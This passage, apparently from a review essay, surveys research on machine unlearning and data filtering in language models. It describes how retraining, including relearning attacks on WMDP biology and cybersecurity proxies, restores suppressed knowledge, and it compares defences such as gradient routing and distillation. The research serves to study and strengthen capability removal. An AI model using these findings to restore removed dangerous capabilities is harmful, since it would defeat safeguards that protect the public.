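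Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They made the language model Llama 3 (8 billion weights) unlearn a set of facts, divided into five parts of 157 questions each. They then retrained the model on four of the parts and tested it on the fifth. Hinton and Sejnowski had used much the same method in 1986, testing a network on words they had left out of retraining.

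The test works only if the tested facts are independent of the retrained ones. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone work out that the game Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the tested facts followed from the retrained ones, the model could infer them, and a high score would not be evidence that it had kept them through unlearning.

Deeb and Roger found out by accident how much this matters. One of their datasets paired invented people with random birthdays, and in an early version some names appeared twice with different dates. With that version, the birthdays seemed to come back after unlearning. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and after they removed the duplicates, most of the birthdays no longer came back after two of the three unlearning methods.

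Those methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also applied them to facts the model had learned in its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They used settings that cost the model at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain set, and calculated

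recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. In one test, much stronger unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

The 88 per cent recovery rate includes lucky guesses, since each question had four possible answers. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25 by guessing, which would count as 36 per cent recovery. If only accuracy above guessing counts, the unlearned model would have recovered about 37 of 45 points, or 81 per cent, which is still most of what the original model knew.

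Because the birthdays were invented, the experiment could include a control model that had never learned them. After training on four parts, the control scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth, not much better than guessing, which confirmed that the birthdays were independent. Among models that had learned and then unlearned the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high with RMU, but below 35 per cent with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the control's score would correspond to a recovery rate of a little over 31 per cent, so these last two methods may have removed almost everything.

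Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because the model had learned them recently, in a short extra round of training. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts taught this way, so they may overstate how thoroughly the methods remove knowledge from a model's original training.

To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained it. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent. However, a model might store each hidden fact in a different place, and then retraining on some facts would not reveal the others. A low score after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was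 removed than a high score is that it survived. The test also cannot cover a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent parts.

### Forgotten aeroplanes

Building a control version of a large language model that never saw the unlearned data would require repeating the model's whole training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025, *From Dormant to Deleted*) instead used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main classifier had learned to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes. They then tried to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

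The experiment used unusual aeroplanes because a classifier can correctly label an ordinary aeroplane without having learned that particular picture. A control model that had never been trained on the unusual ones labelled only about half of them correctly.

After unlearning, the classifiers also got about half of the forgotten aeroplanes right, so by this measure several methods had worked almost perfectly. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on the retain set alone. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100 per cent. One of these methods changes internal representations, much as RMU does. The control had the same further training and stayed at about 50 per cent, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept traces of the pictures.

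Siddiqui and colleagues got a similar result when they chose unusual pictures from all ten classes. The effect was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with pictures the classifier had never trained on. We would expect a weaker effect if further training pulls the weights back towards an old solution, as it did in Hinton and Plaut's networks, because that solution was fitted to the original pictures.

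### Identical answers from different weights

The simplest explanation for these results is that unlearning suppresses knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by giving a model ideal unlearned behaviour.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control model on only the same English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on both languages until the two assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to the next word, so no test of its answers could have distinguished it from a model that had never learned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the control, an effect Ebbinghaus called savings.

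They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the same control. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control. The two imitators had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights. They found the same pattern when the skill to remove was multiplication and division, and the skill to keep was addition and subtraction.

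These models had only 100 million weights, and half of the bilingual model's training was in the language it was later made to unlearn. A dangerous topic would make up a far smaller part of a real model's training. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that testing behaviour alone cannot show that a capability has been removed, because the behaviour was as good as unlearning could make it.

### What further training undoes

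Suppression explains why knowledge can return, but not why it returns so easily, or why some methods resist better than others. Siddiqui and colleagues looked at how far unlearning had moved the weights:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (new value − old value)²)

The unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse had hardly changed the model's weights. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested mixtures of the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. Mixtures of the original classifier and the control performed badly, so the two were separate solutions. With an easily reversed method, every mixture worked well, which suggests that unlearning had left the weights close to the original.

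This evidence is more than a correlation, because Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights further away. Two of these methods resisted further training better than any earlier method the researchers tried, but had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

One of the two, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the classifier on the retain set. Hinton and Sejnowski had done almost the same thing, yet their omitted words improved, whereas most of the omitted pictures stayed forgotten. The noise may have been large enough to destroy what the classifier had stored, or the retraining may have lasted long enough for the early benefit to omitted items to fade. In Hinton and Plaut's linear unit, how far the weights are moved should not matter, because retraining removes the same share of the error after large and small disturbances. Distance presumably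 matters in real networks because they are not linear.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that a random change can move a model a long way without removing anything in particular. They think it matters more which weights change. For each weight, they estimated its importance to the forget set (F) and to the retain set (R), and compared both with the squared change that unlearning had made to it (D):

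score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is high when two patterns line up, so a high score means that unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter to the forget set and not to the retain set. Across 30 unlearned language models, this score correlated at −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that later returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score clearly separates methods that make a few concentrated changes from methods that change all the weights slightly, but it hardly distinguishes among the latter.

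The choice of which weights to change during unlearning should matter, because training changes a weight in proportion to that weight's input, as in Hinton and Plaut's unit. If an input is active for forgotten texts and inactive for retained ones, further training on retained texts will not change the weight, so the effect of unlearning on it will last. Chen and colleagues point out that this protection weakens once further training includes some of the forgotten material, which makes the input active again.

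Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a related explanation in terms of the model's internal activity. Activity varies a great deal from text to text in a few directions and only slightly in the many others. Unlearning mostly changed the activity along the few dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. By a simplified calculation, the share of the change along a direction that retraining reverses is about

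1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If c · T is 3, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change along a direction with a variance of 1, but only 3 per cent along one with a variance of 0.01. The calculation treats the model as approximately linear, so the exact shares are not reliable.

Unlearned knowledge may also return because of the shape of the loss around the unlearned model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO leaves a model at a "sharp" minimum, where even a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss and can undo the unlearning. A flatter minimum should make the unlearning harder to undo. Xiao and colleagues tried a method that looks for one and found that it sometimes helped a little, often while weakening the model's other abilities.

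### The form of the question

Training a model on harmless material can bring unlearned knowledge back, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences in this material matters more than whether its topic is related to the unlearned knowledge, which many had assumed was necessary.

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a model that had learned about all 200 and made it unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could give an author's full name. The first set asked for facts about the unlearned authors other than their names, such as where they were born. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the test.

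With all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions in the same form brought back more of the names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, questions in the same form soon restored forgotten names, but questions about the same authors restored nothing.

To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

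similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

By this measure, "cat" and "cot" score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The questions in the same form averaged a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

The likely reason is that unlearning had suppressed the stock opening of each answer more than the name that came after it. An answer in TOFU starts with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning suppressed the opening more because its words recur in many answers. Retraining on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the name.

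The questions in the same form also asked for the same kind of fact, so retraining may have improved the model's ability to name authors in general. Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier benchmark that had found topic to be the main factor. They showed that much of the apparent advantage of related topics came from unequal amounts of retraining, and in one case meaningless filler text worked about as well as text on the topic. But the similarity scores there ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23, too narrow a range to provide strong evidence for the role of form.

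Sentence form cannot explain the aeroplane result, since the pictures had no sentences. It explains what triggers a return, but some knowledge must have survived to return. In Deeb and Roger's test, the retrained and tested facts were all presented as multiple-choice questions, so retraining may have restored the model's readiness to answer such questions, but it could not have supplied the answers. Yoon's stock phrases are also common to many texts, and they may be part of what varies along Xiao's dominant directions, although nobody seems to have checked this.

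### Right answers that may not be recovered knowledge

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Researchers usually score them by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model does not have to write anything. A researcher who tested unlearned versions of Llama 3 on WMDP's biology questions also read the models' written explanations of their answers.

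The researcher raised the scores of two of these versions by altering their internal activity without retraining them. When an answer changed from wrong to right, the explanation supported the new answer in only 40 per cent of cases for one version and 47 per cent for the other. In the rest, the explanation either did not support the answer or contradicted it. A smaller check on retrained models gave similar results.

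Unlearning had left the models worse at explaining anything, so these figures need to be compared with those for answers that had been right all along. The explanation supported those answers in 63 and 60 per cent of cases. The recovered answers were therefore about two thirds to four fifths as likely to look genuine. The samples were small, and the results depend on how one person classified the texts.

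An increase in the score can also reflect the repair of general damage. One version, unlearned with gradient difference, rose from 26 to 54 per cent on the biology questions after training on unrelated material, but its score on a general exam also rose, from 25 to 55 per cent. Unlearning had apparently damaged the whole model, and the further training had repaired it. Some of the other versions wrote incoherent text even after their scores improved.

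So a recovery rate of 88 per cent may overstate how much a model can explain or use. But a model that reliably picks the right options on a set of independent facts must have some information about them, even if it explains its choices badly. Those choices are enough to show that unlearning left some trace of the knowledge, but what the model writes matters much more for judging whether it could help someone do harm.

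### Methods that resist further training

Chen and colleagues made the clearest comparison with a never-trained control, again using TOFU's invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from its first few words. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. "Utility" measures the model's remaining abilities before any further training.

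| Method | Right after unlearning | After training on retained data | After training on retained and some forgotten data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, gentler | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.195 | 0.555 |
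| Forget-Retain Pruning, stronger | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

Anyone who tested only right after unlearning would have picked RMU as the best method. It had a lower extraction strength than the control and had lost none of its utility. After training that included some of the forgotten data, it had the highest extraction strength. The control barely changed after the same training, so new learning can explain very little of RMU's increase. RMU was also the only method that failed on Deeb and Roger's birthdays dataset.

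Forget-Retain Pruning, Chen and colleagues' own method, sets to zero the weights that matter most to the forget set. The gentler version avoids those that also matter to the retain set. The method comes closest to the control, but the stronger version loses about a quarter of the model's utility. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The score fell from 58 to 43 per cent and was 42 after further training on retained data. That is still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model's score on a general exam had fallen from 79 to 67.

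Lee and colleagues' method relies on their finding that a fresh network can imitate a model's answers without acquiring its hidden knowledge. They first unlearn in the ordinary way, then train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. In some of their tests, the new network relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as the never-trained control. The result depended on how well the first step had worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on the wanted skill and 6.8 per cent on the unwanted one. Distillation helped RMU less than it helped a method that had left accuracy at 80 per cent on the wanted skill and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted one.

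Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

Here α runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with noise, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then teaches the damaged network to imitate the unlearned model. At its strongest, this procedure matched the control's resistance with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. That gives up most of the computing savings that make unlearning attractive. The larger advantage is that developers have to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering the data beforehand means checking all of it. Many developers distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, so they would need less extra computing.

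Xiao and colleagues try to make unlearning avoid the dominant directions. They tested their method on Llama 3.1 with Deeb and Roger's dates of historical events, of which the original model got 68.4 per cent right. After RMU, the model scored 33.0 per cent, and retraining on other dates raised this to 64.3. With their best combination of methods, retraining raised the score only from 25.9 to 30.9 per cent. The model's score on a general exam fell from 65.1 to 63.8. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique they built on, which on its own had limited the score after retraining to 39.4. They had no control model that had never been trained on these dates, but 30.9 per cent is close enough to guessing that little knowledge can have returned in a form this test would detect.

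Other researchers have changed how training adjusts the weights, or the text of the forget set. Choi and colleagues adjusted each of the model's tables of weights as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. When they retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten TOFU data, the model unlearned with this method and NPO stayed close to the never-trained control throughout. Yoon and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget set in many forms before unlearning, so that unlearning had no stock phrases to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning, training on questions in the original form no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember. Both results come from tests on facts about invented authors, which may be easier to unlearn than facts from a model's original training.

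Methods designed to resist relearning do not always do so. Siddiqui and colleagues tested one that had worked for language models, and it gave their image classifiers no additional protection. A high score for ordinary forgetting does not guarantee resistance either. On one TOFU test, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability, while seven other methods scored between 0.22 and 0.83. Its forgetting still weakened when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten data. Some of that change could be new learning, and measuring how much would require giving the same retraining to a control model that had never been trained on the data.

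## Models kept from learning something in the first place

Unlearned knowledge returns easily because most unlearning methods leave much of it in the weights. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a model from learning the material in the first place. The simplest way is to filter it out of the training text. A filtered model is a never-trained control built for actual use. Like a baby who has a stroke before learning any words, it has no earlier ability to regain, though it may still acquire the ability later.

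Knowledge is absent from a model if the weights do not contain it, and suppressed if the weights contain it but the model does not use it. Further training on unrelated text can bring back suppressed knowledge, as it did with the forgotten aeroplanes, but it should not bring back absent knowledge, because neither the text nor the weights contain it.

### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to keep the models from learning any of the biology covered by WMDP, the benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

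The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents that WMDP's developers had collected, then searched all the training text for those terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a weaker version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

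Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46 per cent of WMDP's questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which models judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and they showed no measurable loss of general ability.

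The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after their original training. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted texts, much as RMU does.

Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was a better test of whether the knowledge was absent. It soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

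A model trained on filtered data can still use information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a biology paper before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. They note that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from a model that repeats what it says.

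Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere in its training data.

### Removing words instead of documents

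A document filter misses facts that appear in passing. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained French phrases, and found that it had learned some basic French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data to try to keep models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

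To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train that model. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

These figures measure how little medicine the models knew before further training. When Rathi and Radford then trained them on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as an RMU model to match the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, so document filtering had a far smaller advantage over unlearning than it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

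### Sending knowledge to weights that will be deleted

Filtering relies on classifiers to find the unwanted text, and classifiers make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A higher threshold for flagging would have spared more harmless documents but missed more hazardous ones.

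Gradient routing lets a model learn the unwanted material but controls where the model stores it. Ordinary training changes each weight by −η · g, where g is the gradient, or how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing adds a mask, m. In simplified form,

change in weight = −η · m · g

For text that researchers have marked as unwanted, m is 1 for a designated group of weights and 0 for the rest, so only the designated group learns from that text. The researchers delete those weights after training.

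Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Gradient Routing*, using a small model trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland, and the researchers treated these as unwanted. They added extra neurons to some layers, then trained the model on all the stories. On selected words in the unwanted stories, they slowed or even reversed learning in the original neurons, so the extra neurons did most of the learning. Finally, they deleted the extra neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

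Filtering made the model more resistant to retraining than routing did when Cloud and colleagues had marked every tree story, but routing worked better when they had marked only some. A filtered model learns from any unwanted story the filter misses. In a routed model, the extra neurons already help predict words about trees, so an unmarked tree story leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

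They saw a similar effect when they routed a single word, "California", to one position in a model's running sum. After training, that position was also strongly associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Routing made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. The damage was more obvious in a larger model of 0.7 billion weights, in which Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology. Deleting the designated neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. After a short repair and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still above its original level, by 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. The removal was therefore selective, but retraining on only two documents is a weak attempt to recover the capability.

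### Unmarked Spanish and Wikipedia's biology

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version of Cloud and colleagues' method called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights and let some unwanted material reach them. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the updates normally, then cancel any from marked text that would change weights outside the designated set. They also switch off the designated weights while training on some of the text the model should retain, so that it learns to work without them.

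They tested the method with mislabelled data by training a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the language to remove, and they left a fifth of it unmarked, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the designated weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With masking, it stayed at or below 0.02 even when 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unmarked, and it was lower in larger models. But the largest model had only 64 million weights, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English.

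In the second test, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Masking needed about 6 per cent more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

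When retrained on biology, the masked model needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Some of this resistance may come from the masked model being weaker in general. In the later stages of retraining, it improved much like a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early enough to leave it equally poor at other subjects.

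### Modules that developers can switch off

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer can switch a module on for a trusted user and leave it off for everyone else.

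A model's knowledge score is the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance, so 1 means as good as the ordinary model. When only half the training data was labelled, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were not meant to learn. With GRAM the score was 0.60, and this lower score supports the earlier findings on absorption.

With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly from larger models. Retraining was also less effective at restoring those subjects in larger models, but Roland and colleagues retrained every size on about half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training. The attack therefore became relatively weaker as the models grew. The researchers also trained each of the two largest sizes only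 once.

When a module is off, its knowledge does not affect the model's answers, but it is still in the developer's copy of the weights. Anyone who obtained that copy could switch the module back on, so a developer would have to delete the module before making the model downloadable. Anthropic, which supported the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

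### Copying the behaviour and leaving the traces

Filtering and routing work only for developers who control the original training, but distillation can start from a finished model. As the last section described, Lee and colleagues first make the model unlearn, then train a network with random or partly randomised weights to imitate it. A network that starts from fully random weights learns only from the unlearned model's predictions, so it cannot pick up traces of the unwanted skill that don't affect those predictions. A partly randomised network takes less compute to train, but it inherits some of the old weights and may keep traces of the skill in them.

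To measure how much protection a partly randomised start gives, Lee and colleagues retrained each model on the unwanted skill and calculated

robustness = (P − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

where P is the score of the partly randomised model after retraining, P₀ that of a model with unlearning alone, and P₁ that of a model trained on filtered data. Suppose retraining brings the unlearned model to 60 per cent on multiplication, the filtered one to 20 and the partly randomised one to 30. Its robustness is (30 − 60) / (20 − 60), or 0.75, so it has three quarters of the extra protection that filtering would give.

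More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. When Korean was the unwanted skill, robustness and repair time rose roughly in line with each other, and replacing even 20 per cent of the old weights' contribution helped noticeably. With arithmetic, the benefit was small until the researchers replaced at least 55 per cent. The strength of the random noise mattered much less than how much they reduced the old weights.

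Lee and colleagues also tried a mild version on Gemma 2, a published model with 2 billion weights. They multiplied every weight by 0.75 before the repair and added no noise. The model then resisted retraining on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material better than a model given unlearning alone. But its score on a general exam was nearly 5 per cent lower, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The repair used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data, so a developer with a larger budget might lose less general ability.

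### The cost of learning it anew

Anyone who has a model's weights can teach it what it never learned, but the amount of training this takes varies widely between experiments. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report one of the lowest figures. They filtered medical documents out of the training text of models with up to 1 billion weights. They also tried combining filtering with suppression, in which the model took one step after every 50 steps of ordinary training to make some of the removed medical text less probable.

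The table compares their largest model with Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. It shows how many tokens of the missing subject each needed before it could predict text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model.

| Subject and model | Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million |
| | Weak filter | 85 million |
| | Strict filter | 92 million |
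| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Medicine, 1 billion weights | Document filter | 0.10 million |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Token filter | 0.23 million |
| | Document filter with suppression | 2.09 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles contained about 137 million tokens, so the strictly filtered model needed two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had read, which is close to the amount normally needed to learn the subject. The filtered medical model caught up after reading about 0.0005 per cent as much text as it had seen in training.

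The choice of test probably explains much of this difference. The filtered Wikipedia model had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so it had only the biology left to learn. In the medical experiment, the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, but the test used research papers. A little training on such papers could improve a filtered model's predictions by teaching it their style and vocabulary, without teaching it much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to factual questions, where style helps less, and its filtered models resisted learning the missing material through hundreds of millions of tokens of further training.

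Suppression made the medical model about 20 times slower to catch up than filtering alone. The filtered model serves as the control that was never trained on the subject, so a model can relearn a subject more slowly than such a control learns it. The slowdown from suppression grew with model size, starting at 3 times for 113 million weights, but the benefit was smaller on medical exam questions. By the end of the longest attack, the suppressed model did no worse on those questions than a token-filtered one.

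*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a protein model with 3 billion weights that was trained without data on viruses. On viral proteins, the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.116 lower than an unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning both models on a mixture of viral and other measurements narrowed the gap to 0.063. Training the filtered model on the withheld data left no measurable gap.

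O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not much, since someone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than extra training. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Someone who already had such a collection would face a much smaller obstacle.

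### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. Cloud and colleagues note that much of what a person needs to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A narrow filter leaves that knowledge in place, but a filter broad enough to remove it would make the model useless to biologists. They hope routing can isolate a smaller set of dangerous abilities, but accept that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

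*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data that has passed a filter. It also expresses doubt about how well filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. The experiments on filtering offer little guidance because they mostly tested how well models far smaller than today's best recalled facts or predicted text. A model that can reason through a long problem might work out a missing step from general knowledge of chemistry or biology, even if it could not recall that step when asked directly.

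Developers already filter the training data of some large models. Anthropic has described using a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare their results.

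## Where the brain cases and the model cases agree and differ

Each row of this table takes one main experiment or group of patients from the eight cases.

| What was removed | How fast function returned | Did connections or weights change? | Did the substitute exist beforehand? | How complete was the return? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nif, an area that sends input to the song area HVC, in zebra finches | By the second day | Unknown; HVC's neurons probably became easier to excite | No substitute needed, since HVC already controlled the song's timing | Syllables as before, tempo slower | Recordings from HVC before and after the lesion |
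| Hand area of the motor cortex in two macaques | Over three to four months, after one or two months with no improvement | Probably, but not measured | Yes, the premotor cortex | About 30 per cent of the original dexterity | Silencing the premotor cortex eliminated the recovered grip |
| Parts of the left hemisphere in adults who had a stroke | Fastest in the first month, then slower over a year | Unknown | Partly, since surviving areas on both sides already contributed to language | From nearly complete to very little | Brain scans, and a few patients who lost language again |
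| Much of the left hemisphere's language territory, around birth | Language developed during childhood | Yes, through learning | Only a capacity to learn language | Close to healthy siblings on most tests | Scans and tests alongside siblings |
| Half the neurons of DistilBERT, a small language model | Within two passes through the training data | Yes | Unclear; related neurons may have taken over | A score of 0.915, against 0.937 before | Retraining, without a never-trained control |
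| Three attention heads in GPT-2 small | At once, in the same computation | No | Yes, the backup heads | The right name's lead shrank by only 5 to 11 per cent | Ablating the backups as well |
| Facts that Llama 3 had learned, by unlearning | After retraining on other facts | Yes | The old knowledge was apparently still in the weights | At least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy | Facts left out of the retraining |
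| Biology documents, from a model's training text | Slowly, and only with training on biology | Yes, through new learning | No | Depends on the amount of training | Retraining on biology and on unrelated text |

The brain and model cases overlap in how they recovered. The finches and GPT-2 small recovered quickly because a working circuit was already in place. The macaques took months to regain part of their grip, using a brain area that had not been the main one controlling it, and the filtered model had to learn the missing subject from scratch.

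The case for caution about removing capabilities can be put as an argument by analogy:

1. Local damage to a brain often fails to abolish an ability, because other structures can do the same job, traces of the ability survive, or the remaining tissue can relearn it.
2. Trained models also have parts with overlapping functions, keep traces of what they have learned, and can relearn.
3. So a capability that vanishes after someone edits a model may still be there, or may be easy to restore.

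### Patients who never recover

Many patients never regain their speech or the use of a hand, and famous recoveries such as EG's are not typical. The brain cases therefore give no reason to expect a particular capability to return after a model is edited. The argument relies only on a more limited point which they do support, that a single test soon after the damage cannot establish whether an ability will return.

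Recovery from brain damage tends to fail when the damage destroys both an area and whatever could have replaced it. Developers who want to remove a capability from a model likewise have to deliberately disable both the parts that produce it and any parts that could take over.

Doctors also usually want to restore an ability, whereas developers want to remove one. A macaque with 30 per cent of its old dexterity has recovered badly, and a developer whose model kept 30 per cent of a dangerous skill would have failed to remove it. Epilepsy is closer to the developer's problem because the doctor is trying to stop the brain from doing something. *Degeneracy in epilepsy* (2022) argues that several different changes, in cells or in whole networks, can each make a circuit too excitable. If so, correcting one of them may leave the others to cause seizures.

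### Overlapping functions in evolved and designed systems

Evolved systems, unlike planned ones, tend to have parts with overlapping functions. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) describes what a system gains from this overlap. Suppose some nurses in a hospital can work on ward A or B, and others on B or C. If C is short of staff and A has a nurse to spare, that nurse can move to B, which frees a nurse on B to move to C. The spare nurse on A has helped C without being able to work there. If one group of nurses could work only on A and B, and another only on C and D, spare staff on A could not help C.

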